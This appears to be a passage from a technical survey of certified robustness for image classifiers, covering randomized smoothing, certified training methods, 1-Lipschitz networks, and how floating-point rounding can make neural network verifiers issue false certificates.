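Carlini's results were still the standard of comparison in 2025. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) runs the denoising process several times for each noisy copy and combines the results by vote. With five votes and 10,000 samples, its certified accuracy on ImageNet matched or slightly exceeded Carlini's. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead retrains the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors, which matter most at large radii. On MNIST at radius 1.25, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

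A more basic limitation is that every image gets the same noise level. In Carlini's ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, while σ = 1.0 certified 50.0% and 42.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level by input, choosing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, again with 10,000 samples and α = 0.001. In its experiments, the method performs well at both small and large radii with modest extra computation. The proof compares two Gaussians of the same width, so the chosen σ must be constant throughout the certified ball.

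Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. The usual procedure has hardly changed. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still certifies CIFAR-10 images with 100 samples to pick the class, 10,000 to estimate its probability, and α = 0.001. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast. Because the linear version is only an approximation, the result certifies the real smoothed classifier only if the method also accounts for the approximation error.

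*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, which replaces thousands of evaluations with one. It uses held-out data to adjust the predictions by *conformal calibration*, a statistical technique that controls how often they are too high. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes proxy certificates that take less computation and have marginal guarantees. A marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs that resemble the calibration data, whereas Cohen's guarantee holds for each input separately, including one that an attacker picked because the faster method fails on it.

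### Why large images defeat smoothing in ℓ∞

The best choice of noise depends on the norm. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2, while *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) showed that uniform noise works best for ℓ1 among the distributions tested. If uniform noise between −λ and λ is added to every input value, the certified ℓ1 radius is $2\lambda(p_A-\tfrac12)$. On ImageNet, with 100,000 noise samples per image, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1 was 49%, compared with 40% for the earlier Laplace noise.

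No such remedy has appeared for ℓ∞. Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, which is 388 for an ImageNet image, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.42/255. The common benchmark radius of 8/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier predicted the same class for all 100,000 noisy samples, certifying this radius would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel.

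Could noise of a different shape do better? Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, answered this for noise that is independent and identically distributed across input values, symmetric and continuous. Take a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all input values and changes its answer at a threshold. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, so the threshold lies only a few multiples of σ√d away. Raising every input value by ε raises the sum by εd. A change of order σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the smoothed answer. For $p_A\ge\tfrac12$, their exact bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

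$$r_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

With $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.24σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 1.28σ/√d. Changing the shape of the noise could therefore increase the radius by at most 75%.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) drops the assumption of independence. A guarantee for every base classifier requires that no shift within the ball changes the noise distribution much, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift. The ℓ∞ ball contains shifts of ℓ2 length proportional to ε√d in many perpendicular directions, and the noise must be large enough to mask all of them. Blum, Dick and colleagues prove that the noise variance must grow in proportion to dε² for 99% of the pixels.

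The growth rate is clear, but the proved constant is weak. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.8 between the top two probabilities, the explicit bound with this constant requires an average noise level of only about 0.24, which good classifiers tolerate. Kumar's bound requires 5.4 in the same case. The practical evidence against independent noise is therefore much stronger than the evidence against noise in general.

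Yang and colleagues prove the most general theorem, which even allows the noise distribution to vary from input to input. It limits the certified ℓp radius to at most order $\min(1,\,d^{1/p-1/2})$, which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Besides robustness, they assume that two inputs at distance 1 or more remain distinguishable after smoothing, and they call this assumption very mild. In ℓ∞, however, it also applies to two images that differ in a single pixel, which a useful classifier doesn't need to tell apart.

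The tolerable noise can grow with image resolution. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same image stays recognizable under heavier noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius does not shrink. So far the gain has not been enough to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which needs σ of at least 3.2. At σ = 1.0, the accuracy of Carlini's ImageNet classifier on unperturbed images had already fallen to 60%.

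A similar point applies to a bound in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which caps the ℓ2 radius at 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the cap is about 5σ.

The other way around the barrier is to use more information than the class probabilities. All three 2020 results rely on artificial base classifiers that a trained network need not resemble, such as Kumar's threshold on the sum of the pixels. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that also measures other statistics of the base classifier but was 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius from the Lipschitz continuity of the classifier, along with tighter confidence intervals. This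 loses part of smoothing's appeal, because the certificate then requires a bound on a property of the network.

Li and colleagues wrote in their survey that smoothing could not yet provide nontrivial ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet. Dividing Carlini's ℓ2 radii by 388 gives small but nonzero certified accuracies of 29.5% at 1.3/255 and 13.1% at 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the 65.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255.

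## Training networks so that they can be certified

Even the best verifier can certify ordinarily trained networks only at very small radii. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST to 99.4% accuracy and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to certify 100 test images. On average, it certified 82% of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006, 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008. Networks trained for certification do far better, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, report one with a certified accuracy of 98.5% at a radius of 0.1.

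Networks trained in the ordinary way are hard to certify because their inputs have adversarial examples nearby and because many of their neurons are unstable, which makes bounds loose and exact verification slow. Adversarial training mostly fixes the first problem. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, and it classified 72% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They also estimated the share of unstable neurons by running each network on 50 random perturbations of an image. Adversarial training lowered that share, but on MNIST at radius 0.1, training on interval bounds left only about a third as many unstable neurons as a leading adversarial method.

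### The worst-case loss and its two bounds

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins $g_j$ of the correct class y over each rival j. Robust training aims to minimize the highest value that this loss takes anywhere in the ball:

$$\mathcal L^*(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-g_j(x+\delta)}\Big).$$

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training methods replace it with something cheaper. Adversarial training uses the loss at whatever perturbation an attack finds, which can only be too low. Certified training puts a proved lower bound $\underline g_j$ in place of each margin. The loss falls as margins rise, so the result can only be too high:

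$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \mathcal L^*\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{cert}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline g_j}\Big).$$

Wong and Kolter trained on this upper bound, using the margin bounds from their dual linear program. Those bounds consist of matrix products and simple functions, so backpropagation can differentiate through them. If $\mathcal L_{\text{cert}}$ is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, every $\underline g_j$ is positive, so the image has a certificate.

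On the small example network at the input (0.5, 0.7), with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.45, the true lowest margin is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 0.64. Fast-Lin's lower bound of −0.25 on the margin gives a certified loss of 0.83, and the interval bound of −0.60 gives 1.04.

### Training on interval bounds

In 2018, Gowal and others introduced *interval bound propagation* (IBP), a method for training large networks on interval bounds. The intervals for a layer's neurons together form a box, and according to Melis and colleagues, training on these boxes takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

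The example network shows how this loss changes the weights. Suppose the second unit has output weight −t instead of −1, with t between 0 and 1. The lowest margin in the ball is 0.1 for every such t, because the second unit is off at the worst point. Training against an attack that finds this point therefore does not change t. But the interval bound is 0.1 − 0.7t, and Fast-Lin's is 0.1 − 0.35t, so gradient descent on either certified loss shrinks t. At t = 0, both bounds are exact.

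But the network also loses its only bend. At (0.5, 0.05), for example, its margin changes from −0.1 to 0.35, so it now predicts the other class. If the original prediction was correct, the network has become easier to verify but less accurate. On real data, certified training often lowers *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unperturbed images.

Interval training is hard to start because the boxes of an untrained network are very large. Gowal's group started with a radius of zero and increased it over hundreds of passes through the data, while gradually shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. In 2021, Shi and others shortened this schedule by scaling the initial weights so that the boxes grow at a constant rate, normalizing the values before every ReLU, and adding a penalty that controls which neurons are on. Melis and colleagues increased the radius over 20 to 120 passes,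 depending on the dataset and radius.

### Why looser bounds often train better

In practice, training with tighter relaxations has often produced worse networks. One would expect the opposite, because the certified loss is an upper bound on the loss we care about. Researchers offer two explanations, and both seem plausible.

A network trained on a bound adapts to that bound. Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but training on them produces weights for which they are fairly tight. Mao and colleagues measure this with *propagation tightness*, the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of the interval box. They compute it using a local linear approximation of the network, and find that it is much higher in networks trained for larger radii.

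The other explanation concerns optimization. Work that Mao and colleagues cite found that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous or very sensitive to the weights. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes shows how a jump can arise. Suppose the second unit of the example network has an output weight of +2 and a bias added to its input. At radius 0.45 and a bias of 0.2, its input ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, and CROWN uses a lower line of slope 1. With a bias slightly below 0.2, it uses slope 0. The bound on the margin is −0.8 with slope 1 and about 0.1 with slope 0, although the true minimum and the interval bound are 0.1 in both cases. A tiny change in one bias can therefore move CROWN's bound by 0.9, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

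Training with looser bounds usually gives higher certified accuracy, but there are exceptions. CROWN-IBP computes the neuron ranges with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final margins, so its bounds are usually tighter than plain interval bounds. In the *CTBENCH* results, its certified accuracy was higher than that of interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 (22.1% against 19.8%), but lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%). Moderately tighter bounds can therefore help at small radii, at least when the neuron ranges still come from intervals.

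### Mixing an attack loss with an interval loss

The most successful recent methods use a loss between the two bounds. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others published in 2024, takes a weighted average:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

SABR, from 2023, runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point the attack finds. TAPS splits the network in two, using intervals for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

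None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because they come from a sound verifier after training. The loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify, and a little interval loss is often enough. Melis and colleagues used α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet. Lowering α on Tiny ImageNet raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

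At small radii, mixing adversarial and interval training improves both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy for interval training, and 78.8% and 64.4% for MTL-IBP, a mixed method.

Melis and colleagues changed the attack part of this loss. Their student network is trained to match, on the attacked image, the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean image. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin. If the teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is log 8 ≈ 2.1, and a larger margin doesn't reduce it further.

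The method reached the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks compared on all five benchmarks, but the gains were small, averaging 0.37 percentage points over the best earlier result on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In a separate test at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.37% with an ordinary teacher and 35.85% with the adversarially trained one, so the teacher's robustness seems to contribute about half a percentage point.

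They also compared it with CC-DIST, which trains the student to imitate a teacher's internal features, using the same teacher and training pipeline for both. At 2/255, their method certified 65.2% and CC-DIST 59.8%. I would put little weight on this gap, because they used hyperparameters chosen for their own method, and CC-DIST's published figure is 64.6%.

### How much of the progress is tuning or luck

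Comparisons like this one are a problem throughout the field, so Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, tuned each method, and used the same seven-layer convolutional network and verifier for all of them. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current batch of images.

Tuning raised certified accuracy for nearly every method, and the older methods nearly matched the newer ones. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published figures were 93.10% for interval training and 93.62% for the best newer methods. With tuning, interval training reached 93.80% and the best method reached 93.95%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, tuned interval training trailed the best method by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 images out of 10,000. The newer methods still have an advantage there in clean accuracy, which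 was nearly six points higher for MTL-IBP than for interval training.

A single pair of clean and certified accuracies does not show how a training method trades one for the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue for comparing whole trade-off curves. For each method, they searched for the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new setting based on earlier results, with a fast incomplete verifier during the search and a complete one only at the end. For most methods they found settings that beat published results on both measures. They conclude that recent advances are smaller than reported, especially at larger radii, and that no method is best everywhere. SABR generally does best where clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP where certified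 accuracy is high.

Random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data, are another source of doubt. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.057 percentage points, but that of their certified accuracies at radius 0.007 was 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and they call such results unconvincing.

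I think this goes too far. The tested networks were trained normally, while the surveyed papers mostly concern networks designed or trained for certification. The choice of radius also exaggerates the spread. Average certified accuracy fell by 59 points between radii 0.006 and 0.008, so a 0.001 difference in the radius a verifier can prove for a typical image is enough to change a network's certified accuracy by about 30 points.

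The direct evidence on certified training is much less alarming. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three methods with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.15, 0.32 and 0.90 points in certified accuracy. These are small compared with a five-point improvement but large compared with the differences between the leading ReLU methods at this radius, whose certified accuracies all lie between 35.2% and 35.9%. The ranking of those methods could therefore easily change with the seed.

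Le and Cao's warning against picking the best seed is sound. If we choose a seed by its certified accuracy on the test set, that figure will tend to overstate the accuracy on new images, although each certificate remains valid for its particular network and image. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves to see whether the same seeds did well on both. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images, though with only 50 images per half, chance may explain part of the difference.

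### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞ in 2026

Kaulen also trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report each network's results on 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
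| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, and these alone took about 35 days of computation. They also leave the networks' true robust accuracy uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network may be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% and the standard network's anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%. At 8/255, the verifier leaves few images undecided. A better verifier could add at most 1.3 points to certified accuracy, so further progress has to come from training.

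The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the radius. With ordinary training, the standard architecture gets 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on Tiny ImageNet, according to Mao and colleagues. Training for certification lowers accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and by six or seven on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the drop is 34 points, and the network makes nearly five times as many errors on unperturbed images. On MNIST the drop is below one point even at radius 0.3. It's hard to see why anyone would deploy the 8/255 network on CIFAR-10 unless attacks were very common or a wrong answer under attack was far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

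Adversarial training is the obvious alternative when a proof isn't needed. The next table compares *CTBENCH* results for EDAC, the stronger of the two adversarial training methods it tests, with those for whichever certified training method had the highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | EDAC: clean | EDAC: under attack | Certified training: clean | Certified training: under attack | Certified training: certified |
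|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.0% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

EDAC's certified accuracy is close to zero in every row, judging by the first ten images. A better attack could lower its accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack is a strong test, and most of EDAC's lead is probably real. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, making a network certifiable then lowers robustness by about seven points and clean accuracy by about 25. Kaulen's newer networks narrow the gap in clean accuracy to about 22 points at that radius and to under six at 2/255. These figures are for small networks. Adversarial training also works on much larger ones, which do better under attack, so the gap to the best uncertified models is wider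 than the table shows.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

SortNet (2022), a network without ReLUs, has the highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.4% with a clean accuracy of 54.8%. It builds on units that compute an ℓ∞ distance, such as $\|x-w\|_\infty$ for a learned point w. By the triangle inequality, a change in x changes the output of such a unit by at most the ℓ∞ norm of that change. A network made of these units therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in ℓ∞, however many layers it has. SortNet compares less favorably at small radii, with 56.9% certified accuracy at 2/255.

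In ℓ2 the usual building block is the *orthogonal matrix*, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Because it stretches every direction equally, it removes the mismatch between layers that makes the product of layer norms such a loose bound in ordinary networks. The first layer of the example network happens to be √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why the product of the network's layer norms equalled its largest gradient in ℓ2.

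If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two scores changes at a rate of at most √2, so the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network, with no verifier or sampling. The activation functions should also preserve distances as far as possible. ReLU loses information by setting all negative values to zero, so these networks often use the absolute value or sort values in pairs instead.

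Orthogonality is expensive to maintain during training, because an ordinary gradient step destroys it. Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every step, using matrix inverses, square roots or long series. *LipNeXt* moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another:

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(A),\qquad A^{\mathsf T}=-A.$$

The exponential of such a matrix A is always orthogonal. With a learning rate around 0.001, A is small, so *LipNeXt* usually uses only the first three terms of the series, I + A + A²/2, and adds more when A is larger. With only these three terms, the resulting matrix changes a vector's length by at most about one part in five million. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

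Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels in most image networks, are a further obstacle. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. The architecture therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

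These changes made it possible to train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. The table compares them with earlier 1-Lipschitz designs, using a separate network for each of the two ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255: clean | Radius 36/255: certified | Radius 1: clean | Radius 1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
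| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement is large at radius 1, but at 36/255, BRONet with extra training images comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt network's certified accuracy with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Larger networks do reach higher certified accuracy when the training data stay fixed. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making a network four times as deep, from 32 to 128 layers, raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

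On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters has 85.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 73.2% at radius 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. With generated training images and 512 million parameters, these figures rise to 92.7%, 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%. The clean accuracy is as good as that of many ordinary networks, but the radii are small.

Randomized smoothing remains well ahead on ImageNet at larger ℓ2 radii. At radius 1, Carlini's diffusion method reaches 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take far less computation.

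## Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A certificate is usually a theorem about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation, often to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The resulting error depends on the number format and the order of the additions, which the hardware and software determine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound.

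### A sum that depends on its order

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Suppose a margin is the sum

$$8 + 4\cdot10^{-7} + 4\cdot10^{-7} - 8 - 5\cdot10^{-7} = 3\cdot10^{-7}.$$

A computer that works from left to right first adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8. This term is less than half the spacing, so the sum rounds back to 8, and the second small term is lost in the same way. Subtracting 8 leaves zero, so the computed margin is −5 × 10⁻⁷ and the predicted class changes. If the computer adds the two small terms first, their total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ is more than half the spacing. Adding 8 then gives a sum that rounds up to the next representable number, and the computed margin is about +4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

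A similar sum can distinguish number formats. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. They also note that parallel hardware can change the order of additions from run to run, so the same input can get slightly different scores.

### False certificates

Errors this small matter only if the margin is almost zero somewhere in the ball, so Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed a certified image until MIPVerify barely certified it, then used MIPVerify to find the point in the ball with the lowest margin. Starting from that point, they made random pixel changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and kept those that lowered the margin the network actually computed.

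They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, using five convolution implementations available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. The attack succeeded in 50% of cases with the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has more rounding error, and in 12.5% with the most resistant implementation. They chose borderline images, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary certificates.

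CROWN avoided this problem because its bounds were too loose to certify any of the dimmed MNIST images, although it certified 29 of the 32 originals. Jia and Rinard then built a network to defeat CROWN. One of its two class scores is the output of a ReLU unit whose input never exceeds zero in real arithmetic, and the other is a constant 10⁻⁷. CROWN proves that the constant is always the larger score, but rounding can push the unit's output above 10⁻⁷. The attack succeeded on all five implementations.

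In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding inside a complete verifier. The verifier reported their networks as robust even though they contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. According to Szász and colleagues, the weakness was in the mixed-integer solver and does not affect sound verifiers based on bound propagation.

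Szász and colleagues' own attack does work on those verifiers, as it did on every verifier they tested. Their backdoors are triggered by the machine the network runs on, regardless of the input. A sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can trigger a backdoor because its value depends on the precision and the order of operations. The network behaves well in real arithmetic but can flip its predictions in the attacker's chosen environment. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because its proof then applies to the function the network computes in real arithmetic, which differs from the one it computes when deployed.

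### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Lipschitz certificates are usually loose, and this slack may absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions and is formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a proof that the program is correct. On three normally deployed 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also attacked every certified test image at the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. The attack could have missed some, but the practical risk for an honestly trained 32-bit network looks small.

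The rounding error can be much larger if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. To see why this works in the small example network, let its first unit receive x₁ + x₂ + 2²⁴, and let the output layer subtract 2²⁴ before it subtracts 0.2. In real arithmetic, the output near (0.5, 0.7) is unchanged, so the exact ℓ∞ distance is still 0.5. But just above 2²⁴, 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. Suppose the computer adds x₁ and x₂ first. At (0.5, 0.7), their sum of 1.2 is rounded to 2, and the classification is still right. At (0.2, 0.7), only 0.3 away, the sum of 0.9 is rounded to 0, and the computed margin is −0.2 instead of 0.7.

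Murray's altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found another ordinary 8-bit image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images. This is a concern for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to trust a downloaded network.

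### What it costs to account for rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the easy remedy of verifying a slightly larger radius than needed, because the extra distance is not guaranteed to cover the rounding error and an attacker can design the network to enlarge that error.

*Outward rounding* is more rigorous. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its intervals always contain the real-number result, and it can add an allowance for the network's own rounding. But the analysis must match the order of operations used in deployment, or cover every order that might be used. For example, if the verifier computes the earlier sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, no rounding occurs and the interval is [1, 1]. A 32-bit network that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which is outside that interval.

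The allowances also accumulate from layer to layer. Murray measured the loss for GPUPoly, a linear-relaxation verifier that accounts for rounding, and compared it with a new Lipschitz method. That method starts from the fact that a rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, as Goodfellow had pointed out about CLEVER. It keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number margin and separately bounds how far the computed margin can be from the real one, both at x and anywhere in the ball. If $\tilde g(x)$ is the computed margin and the two error bounds are $E_x$ and $E_{\text{ball}}$, the certificate requires, for every rival class,

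$$\tilde g(x)-L\varepsilon-E_x-E_{\text{ball}}>0.$$

The table gives certified accuracy with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding. "Measured" means Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters, here in 47 classes.

| Network | Lipschitz, real numbers | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit, measured | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
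|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

Murray trained or chose these networks for Lipschitz certification, which favours the Lipschitz method, but GPUPoly had the easier task of certifying only the ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. The Lipschitz method loses most on CIFAR-10 because its error bounds grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large relative to the radius. Both tools lose nothing in 64-bit arithmetic but certify no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

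The new method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks. Its error bound holds for any order of addition within a weighted sum, which answers part of Szász and colleagues' objection. The bound does not yet cover hardware-specific routines or low-precision accelerators, and Murray's implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

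Exact arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier but makes it much slower. Tobler and colleagues' method needs tens of hours to bound the norm of the CIFAR-10 network's first layer, whereas Murray's 64-bit version, which tracks its own rounding error, bounds all the layers in about 20 seconds. The formal proofs are also limited in scope. Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct for networks that run in real arithmetic, so the false certificates did not contradict the proof. Murray's theorems about rounding are machine-checked too, but the program that applies them is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

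Another option is to restrict the network's weights and activations to widely spaced values, so that the true output is always a multiple of some fixed step. Jia and Rinard point out that when the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the output to the nearest multiple eliminates the error. Such networks are less flexible, and researchers know less about training them to be robust.

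### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. VNN-COMP tests for them by comparing the tools' answers, so it needs a reliable way to judge counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to violate the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance. If a property was true as written but false with the tolerance, two tools could give contradictory answers and both be correct.

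Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software version on a CPU. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample refutes any claimed proof. If it violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but the reference run also has rounding errors, so borderline cases still depend on the chosen software.

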